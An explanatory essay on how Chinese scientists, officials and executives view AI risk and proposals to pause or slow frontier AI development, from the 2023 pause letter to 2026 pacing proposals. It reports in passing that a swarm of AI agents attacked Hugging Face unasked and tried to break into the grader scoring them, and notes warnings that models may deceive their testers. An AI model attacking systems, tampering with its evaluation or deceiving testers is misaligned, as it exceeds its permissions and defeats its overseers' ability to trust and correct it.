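# Chinese views on AI risk and on whether AI development should be paused

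## The proposals to pause AI and who speaks about them in China

Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners and company heads, most of them in the United States and Europe, have proposed several times that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) stop or slow their work. Some scientists in China have backed a pause. Other commentators think that nobody can halt a technology already so widely used, and that China has more urgent things to do. Officials want development to continue under safety rules, and some writers suspect that calls to slow down protect American firms. These views matter outside China too, because Chinese laboratories are the main competitors of American ones, and American executives cite that competition as a reason not to stop.

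A pause here means stopping the training of AI systems above a stated level of capability, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. A slowdown, or pacing, slows the advance of capabilities without stopping it. Both kinds of proposal concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Supporters mostly fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some also fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future.

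### Using AI, training it, and letting it build its successor

A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract is using a finished model. The developer has already set its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers, and her questions do not by themselves make it more capable. She could therefore keep using the chatbot if developers stopped training models.

Training is the earlier work of setting those parameters. The developer passes enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts them, for weeks or months, on many thousands of chips. The longest stage is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text before the developer shapes it into an assistant. Only a few organisations have enough compute, the processing power of advanced chips in data centres, to train a frontier model, so a limit on such training directly restricts very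 few people.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Most laboratories already use AI tools to write code and carry out tasks in building new models, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which follows reporting by Politico. In the full version, AI would create its successor almost entirely on its own. The worry is that if each model builds the next one quickly, people may have no chance to examine one generation before it has produced another.

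### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

The best-known proposal, and the most precise about time, is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, built AI models. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It did not explain how anyone would verify that the laboratories had paused.

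The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) soon clarified that the call implied no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. It also described the limit as applying to models "larger" than GPT-4, where the letter says "more powerful". Anyone turning the letter into a binding rule would have had to choose between the two. Size is the number of parameters, which OpenAI had not published for GPT-4, while power is a judgement about what a model can do.

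On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter statement with a different demand. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at essentially every intellectual task. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. "Ban" is a fair description if the two conditions are kept in mind, although nobody can say when or whether they would be met. The statement sets no end date and no procedure for establishing that scientists agree. Unlike the 2023 letter, it would allow developers to train models somewhat better than the best existing ones.

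Two documents from the summer of 2026 asked for less than a pause. In June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a report on AI systems that help to build their successors. In July, employees of AI companies issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Both asked for the tools to carry out a later slowdown if one became necessary. This request addresses a practical obstacle, which is that a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground and cannot easily find out whether its rivals have slowed as well.

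By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the slowdown itself. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on computers with little supervision, had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei worried, though not as a measured forecast, that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

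His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*.

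Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. This argument assumes that current models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. A supporter of the 2023 letter could reply that the pause was also meant to give time for building institutions, which did not require advanced models.

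On 30 November 2026 Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles:

- Developers would assess risks before releasing a model, and also, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported, before training it or using it internally.
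- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) noted the same phrase as in September, "employee-like access".
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to develop its successors. This is the "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
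- The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei rejects a general pause, but the last of these, a legal power to block training until safeguards catch up, is a conditional pause applied to one model at a time. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he wanted the American government to be able to halt development temporarily. The American congressman Greg Casar thought this did not go far enough and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

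Anthropic also took steps of its own, though smaller than those it wants in law. It will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, and it has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would last at least six weeks. He called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

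Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would look mainly at monitorability, which is whether people can still follow what a model is doing. In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

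Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the negative average log probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave equal probability to 20 words would score 20, and a better predictor scores lower. This at least gives a number, which the 2023 letter lacked. But OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

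The two November essays differ most over who decides. Amodei wants a law backed by public agencies or licensed testers. Altman and Brockman want shared standards among laboratories but do not say who would enforce them. They describe the difficulty of acting alone when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they call a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards.

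A person may therefore reject one of these proposals and accept another. For example, someone who thinks a six-month pause is pointless may still favour compulsory testing. None of the proposals would withdraw AI systems already in use, so an objection to removing AI from hospitals and factories does not apply to any of them.

### Who speaks in China, and for whom

The Foreign Ministry speaks for the government. Its spokespeople deliver agreed positions at regular press briefings, so their answers are good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to hear but reveal little about any internal debate. Xinhua is the state news agency, and the *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. An editorial in the paper's own name carries official weight that a professor's guest column does not. Commentators at *Global Times*, a tabloid from the *People's Daily*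 publishing group, often take a harsher tone than the diplomats, and foreign readers tend to overestimate how official they are.

Scientists and scholars are harder to classify because many of them hold several posts. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, discusses three senior researchers whose careers illustrate the difficulty. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Zhou Bowen directs its counterpart, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and previously spent years at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. Zhang Bo, who helped found the field in China, is dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University and chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products and so benefits from concern about AI security.

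Some of these people advise the government, so they can influence policy but have no authority to announce it. Several took part in a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, where Chinese experts responded to the November essays. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, identified Gao Wen as director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI. Xue Lan, who moderated, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Gong Ke runs a research institute on AI development strategy. When Gao said that "development is paramount", he was voicing a priority that Chinese leaders share, but a reporter who wrote "China rejects slowdown" on that basis would be wrongly treating him as a government spokesman.

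Advisers still deserve attention because Xi Jinping does not set all policy in China. The analyst Matt Sheehan describes a "world of ideas" in which experts help to frame policy before officials settle it. Companies also have some freedom. Logogram judges that the party-state constrains and prods them but does not fully drive them. A Chinese company head who comments on a slowdown has to satisfy a regulator and sell products, and these two motives will often favour the same position.

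### Reading statements made under political constraint

Disagreeing publicly with the authorities can be risky in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities suspended the share listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which would have been the largest in history. They gave regulatory reasons, and Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months. The case concerned finance, but every technology executive in the country could see the risk of criticising policy. Since then, if such executives don't openly criticise a policy, that has been only weak evidence that they agree with it.

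The same caution applies to AI. Logogram explains that experienced figures generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they believe it. Some experts may also talk about AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. Logogram finds this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is.

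The statements are still some indication of what the experts think, because experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet settled its view. The statements also do not seem intended to deceive foreigners. Most of the material that Logogram collected is in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and much of it comes from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. In 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected China had no parallel conversation about AI's risks, but this material suggests that it does.

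A public statement is better evidence of what a speaker believes if he would have been unlikely to make it without believing it. A Chinese official risks nothing by praising rapid development, so such praise reveals little about his private view, though it helps to show the official line. General remarks about safety are also weak evidence, because the leadership makes them itself. A specific warning that someone repeats for years, starting before the subject was fashionable, is stronger evidence. Zhang Bo told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. His post at RealAI is a reason to discount this somewhat, but not to ignore it.

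Spending is another check, and it separates Zhou from Huang, who sound rather alike. Zhou says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his Shanghai laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubts this is achievable, and Logogram finds that the Beijing academy he chairs has produced little safety research. That may reflect the academy's budget and mission more than his convictions, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

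## The case for a pause made by Chinese scientists

Zeng Yi signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 and was still saying publicly in early 2026 that it would be better to slow down. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, and works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as a member of a national committee that helps to shape China's AI governance and as head of a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. These posts give him a professional reason to talk about danger, but he could lose them if he strays too far from official policy.

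### Why six months was necessary and too short

In an interview published on 12 May 2023 in *Wenhui Bao*, a Shanghai daily, Zeng explained why he had signed the call for a pause (Shen 2023, *对话曾毅*, "A conversation with Zeng Yi"). He said that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all preparing to build large models, but few of them talked about how to prevent the risks. He thought people were therefore experimenting too early and too aggressively with something they had not prepared for, and that a pause would give them time to think and to deal with some of the risks first. He suggested trying six months, and said that achieving something in that time would be much better than making no preparations. But he did not believe six months was long enough to think the risks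 through and guard against them.

Zeng also said that whenever the technology moves a step forward, ethics and safety must move a step forward too. Taken literally, this rule means that nobody could set the length of a pause in advance, because it would depend on how quickly the safety work went. Zeng did not draw that conclusion in the interview, and he offered no test for deciding when training could resume.

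Existing systems could already cause most of the harms he described. He said AI could fabricate information that destroyed social trust, and that people in many fields were trying to replace human decision-makers with a tool that cannot bear responsibility. He did not think the tool was truly intelligent, and believed a large model has no sense of self, so it cannot put itself in another person's place or understand emotion. This view is compatible with wanting a pause, because the danger comes from how people use the models and how much they trust them.

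However, a pause in training would have left GPT-4 in use and would not have stopped any false images and bad decisions that came from existing models. The best defence of Zeng's position is that a pause would have prevented new risks while people dealt with the old ones. But rules on labelling AI content and on delegating decisions to machines would have addressed his examples more directly. He also wanted such measures, and in the same interview he called for legislation, safety principles and technical safeguards.

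Shen's longer article in the same issue quoted calmer Chinese experts. Liang Zheng, a deputy dean at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, described the Collingridge dilemma: regulators cannot foresee the effects of a technology that does not yet exist, and once it exists, acting may be too late or too expensive. He thought people had escaped it many times by adapting as they went. Manufacturers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century after the car's invention. Liang admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but he considered the response timely, since Chinese regulators had published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT. His car comparison works for dangers that first appear in small accidents, but it helps little with a danger whose first serious accident might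 be irreversible, the kind Zeng turned to that summer.

### Two arguments about extinction

On 18 July 2023 Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as briefers invited under rule 39, which lets the Council hear people it considers competent on a subject. Zeng therefore spoke as an expert, and China's ambassador gave the government's position separately.

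Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short term and the long term, and he gave a different reason for each. The full text is in *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. His short-term reason, which does not involve superintelligence, is that people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that current AI has no understanding of life or death. He did not describe how this would lead to extinction, but his other remarks suggest that he had war in mind. He said that AI must never directly make decisions that destroy human life, that using it to automate negotiations between states could be catastrophic, and that people must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He added that for human control over weapons to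 be real, operators must not face more information than they can process.

The long-term reason for a pause is that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and doing so may take decades. Zeng said his preliminary research suggested that people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. This is unusual, because most safety researchers try to solve the problem by changing the machine. In a March 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. His reasoning may be that an AI that learned from human conduct how the strong treat the weak would find little reason to protect anyone.

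The two arguments call for different remedies. Human control over weapons would address much of the short-term danger without any limit on training. People who quote Zeng do not always distinguish the two arguments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, included the passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, but cut the short-term reason. The shortened quotation makes it look as if all his fear concerned superintelligence.

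Zeng asked the Security Council to consider a working group on AI, peace and security, where experts could agree more easily than diplomats. He did not ask it for a pause. Yet his long-term argument supports a much longer delay than the six months proposed in the letter he had signed. If it may take decades to give a superintelligence a reason to protect people, it would be sensible to demand that nobody build one until somebody has solved that problem.

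Zeng came closer to that demand in February 2026, when Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*, interviewed him about the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. China Daily published the English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng distinguished artificial general intelligence, which he called a tool with broad prospects and abilities at or near the human level, from superintelligence, which he expects to be more like a living thing with its own consciousness. His warnings were about superintelligence. In the current training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng predicted that this method would probably fail on a superintelligence. He said the ideal would be an AI that developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism for itself. Nobody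 knows how to produce these qualities in a machine or how to check that they are genuine, so on his account the safety problem is far from solved.

He came to the milder conclusion that it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success and risk an irreversible disaster. He also said that countries with advanced AI, which in 2026 plainly included China, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He made these points alongside praise for the government's governance initiative and for coordinating development and safety. A *People's Daily* commentator was willing to ask him about the subject, which shows that a Chinese scientist could publicly argue for slowing down, but not that the Party agreed with him.

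### Other supporters of the 2023 letter

Several other people in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the letter, for rather different reasons. The South China Morning Post interviewed some of them for *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One, named Cai, thought AI would grow beyond what people could imagine in only a couple of years, where others had expected decades or centuries. He said nobody could simply pray that a stronger AI would still feel compassion for humans, and he wanted to use the remaining time to coach it to be good. Another, named Zhang, did not agree with everything in the letter but signed because he hoped for a better system for coordinating the big companies' work on large models. He was also worried about jobs.

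Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, also signed. He explained that his university would ask students to pause their use of ChatGPT, rather than pause the training of AI, for one semester so that it could decide how the technology fitted into teaching and assessment. Ngan was concerned about students' work, whereas Cai feared for the human species, so the number of Chinese signatures is weak evidence of how many people shared Zeng's fears.

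Two state newspapers went beyond reporting the letter. On 3 April, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an unsigned opinion column in *China Daily*, endorsed a pause outright. It said it was time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems and called this the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. Ten days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, carried a signed opinion piece, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023). OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and Gong answered that the point was now. Gong found the letter imperfect but its spirit correct, quoted an American signatory on the need to slow down, and ended by calling for regulation. The piece shows sympathy for a slowdown more than support for the letter's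 exact terms. *Wenhui Bao*, which printed Zeng's arguments beside Liang's, took no side on the pause.

Both endorsements appeared in English, so they were hardly an attempt to change minds in China. They also involved little sacrifice, because no Chinese company had a model as capable as GPT-4 in April 2023, and a pause above that level would have held back OpenAI while Chinese laboratories caught up. Even so, the caption to the photograph above the China Daily column reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or a slowdown.

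### A concern older than ChatGPT

Chinese worries about advanced AI predate the letter. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese documents, found that technical experts in China had been concerned about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s. In 2019 Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which dealt with long-term planning as well as present uses. That year Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, also led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. The subject reached government policy in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the advisory body that produced them.

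These early texts did not argue against building human-level AI, and some of them welcomed it. According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun wrote in 2015 that he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the human brain. He hoped that such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence. They named three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness". They proposed better understanding, control and standards, but not a halt. Logogram finds much of the paper confused; for example, it uses "consciousness" to mean several different things. The paper is therefore better evidence that Chinese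 researchers had taken up the problem than that they knew how to solve it.

By 2023 the technical work was growing, according to Singer and colleagues. Chinese researchers published surveys of alignment methods and built tests such as SALAD-Bench, which checks, among other things, whether a language model would help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. Chinese scientists had also begun to sign international statements. In May 2023 more than 370 experts and executives endorsed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified the three as Zeng and two Tsinghua scholars, Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan. The heads of OpenAI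 and Anthropic also signed the statement and went on building larger models, so signing it is not evidence that someone wanted a pause.

### Andrew Yao and proof before training

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the most eminent of the Chinese scientists who warn about AI. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and he trains many of the country's best students in an undergraduate programme that bears his name. Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to Singer and colleagues. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once they become sufficiently intelligent, according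 to MIRI, which cites a South China Morning Post report of 24 June. He also called for attention to "existential risks", according to the same report.

Deception can make pre-release tests unreliable, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Requiring developers to test their models would then not be enough, since they would also need a reason to trust the tests.

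In October 2023 Yao was one of four scientists who convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford. The others were Zhang Yaqin, the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. It contains the most detailed set of limits that senior Chinese scientists had endorsed up to then:

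- Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, including copies and derivatives of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download.
- Governments would monitor large data centres and track accidents, while independent auditors would examine the security and safety of frontier models.
- Governments would set red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, with every copy.
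- For the most advanced models, developers would have to show regulators, during training and again before release, that the system would not cross those lines.
- Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some news reports gave the figure as 30 per cent.

The fourth of these requirements comes close to a pause, though the word does not appear. A developer who could not satisfy the regulator during training would have to stop until it could. Bengio and Russell said so in the announcement, and Russell added that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems". The two Chinese conveners made softer remarks. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for working together as a global community. All four signed the same text, so the difference may only reflect what each thought wise to emphasise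 at home.

The Chinese version of the statement is firmer than the English one. In English, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in Chinese the signatories believe it will pose such a risk. In English, developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence. Neither version defines the red lines or what would count as proof. A lenient regulator could therefore approve everything, and a strict one could stop the whole field, since no one in 2023 could prove that a frontier model would never do something dangerous.

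Two years later, Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, as The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported. Signatories disagree about how far this resembles a pause. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The American blogger Zvi, who also signed, places it between the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He reads it as letting developers continue with ordinary AI, but not with anything that might plausibly become a superintelligence. On that reading, the call is for a pause that has not yet begun, and how soon it would affect companies depends on how close they are to superintelligence.

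The table sets out what each statement called for and names some of the people in China who signed it.

| Statement | Main demand | Signatories in China include |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Chen Yongli (founder of the start-up Edgenesis), Alfonso Ngan |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin, Zhan Xianyuan |
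| First International Dialogue on AI Safety, October 2023 | Registration, audits, red lines and shutdown | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No superintelligence until two conditions are met | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |
| Fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, April 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled attacks | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |

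Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* online, and its 71,390 signatures include 5,000 from another organisation's petition. The total therefore matters less than the signatures of people like Yao, who understand the technology and have a reputation to protect.

The latest of these statements concerns a different danger, that of people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that Yao and Zhang met Bengio, Russell and others at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a report from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, summarises their warning that, on present trends, groups with limited technical ability could within a year gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. The signatories asked governments to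 work together against cyberattacks and biological misuse. A government could respond to this danger by restricting access to a model without stopping the training of the next one.

### The panel in Washington

At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue spoke alongside Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal at a public meeting in Washington that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four argued that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome rather than science fiction and that existing assessments might understate the risk. They compared managing the risk to nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

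Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk to humans, and no practical way to do it. Xue complained that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. He proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology together, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks. He described China's method as learning by doing, in which regulators start with general principles and add more specific rules as the technology develops. That method depends on continued development, because regulators learn from existing systems.

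Neither man seems to have asked for a pause. Xue's own institute published the account and might have left out an awkward remark. But MIRI, which would have wanted to quote a Chinese call for a halt, selected lines from the same meeting and found no such call. Zeng did supply the main premise for one, that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. It is natural to conclude from this that nobody should build it yet.

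### From accepting the risk to wanting a pause

The best Chinese case for stopping combines Zeng's premise with the rule Yao signed in 2023. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence safe, finding out may take decades, and a mistake could be irreversible. Developers should therefore have to prove safety before they build, and stop if they cannot. This case holds even if superintelligence is far off and current models aren't intelligent, but it depends on putting the burden of proof on developers and on someone being able to enforce the rule everywhere. A government that shared all of Zeng's fears could still refuse to stop if it expected a foreign rival to continue.

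Many Chinese experts accept that AI is dangerous but do not conclude that its development should be paused. Huang Tiejun is the clearest example because he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and never withdrew his support. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared, which Logogram rightly calls implausible, as OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he said that one should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and should build stronger shields instead. Logogram points out that a six-month pause would not make existing AI less capable, though it would interrupt further development. If Huang is right to doubt that investment in safety will ever match investment in development, safety will fall further behind, and slowing development begins to look necessary.

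Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should advance as fast as capability leads to a similar conclusion. He calls it the "AI-45° Law" because a line plotting one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. He says safety work is lagging. A developer could restore the balance by speeding up safety research or by holding capability where it is until safety catches up. Zhou prefers the first. If that failed, his rule would seem to require the second, which would amount to a pause, but Logogram does not report him saying so.

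Zhang Bo, a veteran Tsinghua scientist, has said that machines cannot become intelligent and also obey people completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, more safety research might not remove this conflict. He expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them, and wants such machines restricted and regulated. If control is lost at that point, regulation seems useful only if it keeps developers from reaching it. Zhang has not made that argument himself. He recommends close supervision of research and use, with international cooperation on common standards.

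Scholars in a 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai take seriously the risk that superintelligence poses to human existence, and propose ethical contracts between people and robots. An automated system would watch for ethical friction, and people would deliberate on the conflicts it could not settle. The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive and will honour the contract. Zeng's question to the Security Council also applies here: what practical reason would a superintelligence have to do so?

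## The argument that AI is too embedded to halt and that China must build algorithms, compute and data

Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down assumes that somebody can stop the training of stronger models. Many people in Chinese companies and universities doubt this, and some think a stop would be bad for China even if it were possible. Between them, they make three claims: AI is already too widespread to halt, halting it would do more harm than good, and China's real task is to close its gaps in algorithms, compute and data. Few people have made all three, and none depends on the others. If nobody can halt AI, the harm from halting it hardly matters, and China could improve its chips and algorithms whether or not the leading laboratories paused.

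### The companies that refused a pause in 2023

On 30 March 2023, executives of several Chinese technology companies rejected the pause letter, which was dated eight days earlier. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, told the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan, that once technology advances "there is no way to stop or reverse it" (China Daily, 2023). She opposed stopping or slowing "GPT-4 related technology" but wanted more work on safe and controllable AI. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the search company Baidu, told the forum that Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much.

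Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, expected GPT to start an industrial revolution more important than the invention of the internet. He said that China had to catch up because the technology would raise productivity and therefore national competitiveness. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reports that he said the evolution of AI was no longer subject to individual will, and that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development. Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023) reports a Weibo post in which he estimated that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was too early to worry about the risks.

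Zhou's remark about security only half answers the letter. Development may keep a country from falling behind its rivals, but it does not make a model easier to control. The remark sounds like a fuller answer because the Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety.

Du, Shen and Zhou all worked for companies building rivals to ChatGPT, so their opposition is unsurprising. Oddly, though, if Zhou's estimate was right, the letter's proposal would not have restricted those companies for about two years. Du rejected something much broader than the letter proposed, since "GPT-4 related technology" would include her own company's weaker models.

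Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also objected, but for a different reason from Du, who thought that people could not stop AI. Jin told Global Times that nobody should call for a halt to technology, because human civilisation should be able to move forward.

### Too widespread to stop

Du and Zhou were talking about technological progress in general, and neither cited the number of hospitals or factories that depended on AI. Nobody prominent in China seems to have argued explicitly that the economy depends too much on AI to halt it. The closest statements are anonymous survey comments from April 2023 in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), where some respondents wrote that a true stop was impossible.

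Chinese organisations use AI more widely than they did then. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era"), the Fudan University philosopher Wang (2025) described how models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek had spread within months of their release. Web portals, cloud platforms and government systems had connected to them, and people were using them in medicine, education and business. Wang called this a lesson in AI for the whole population on an unprecedented scale.

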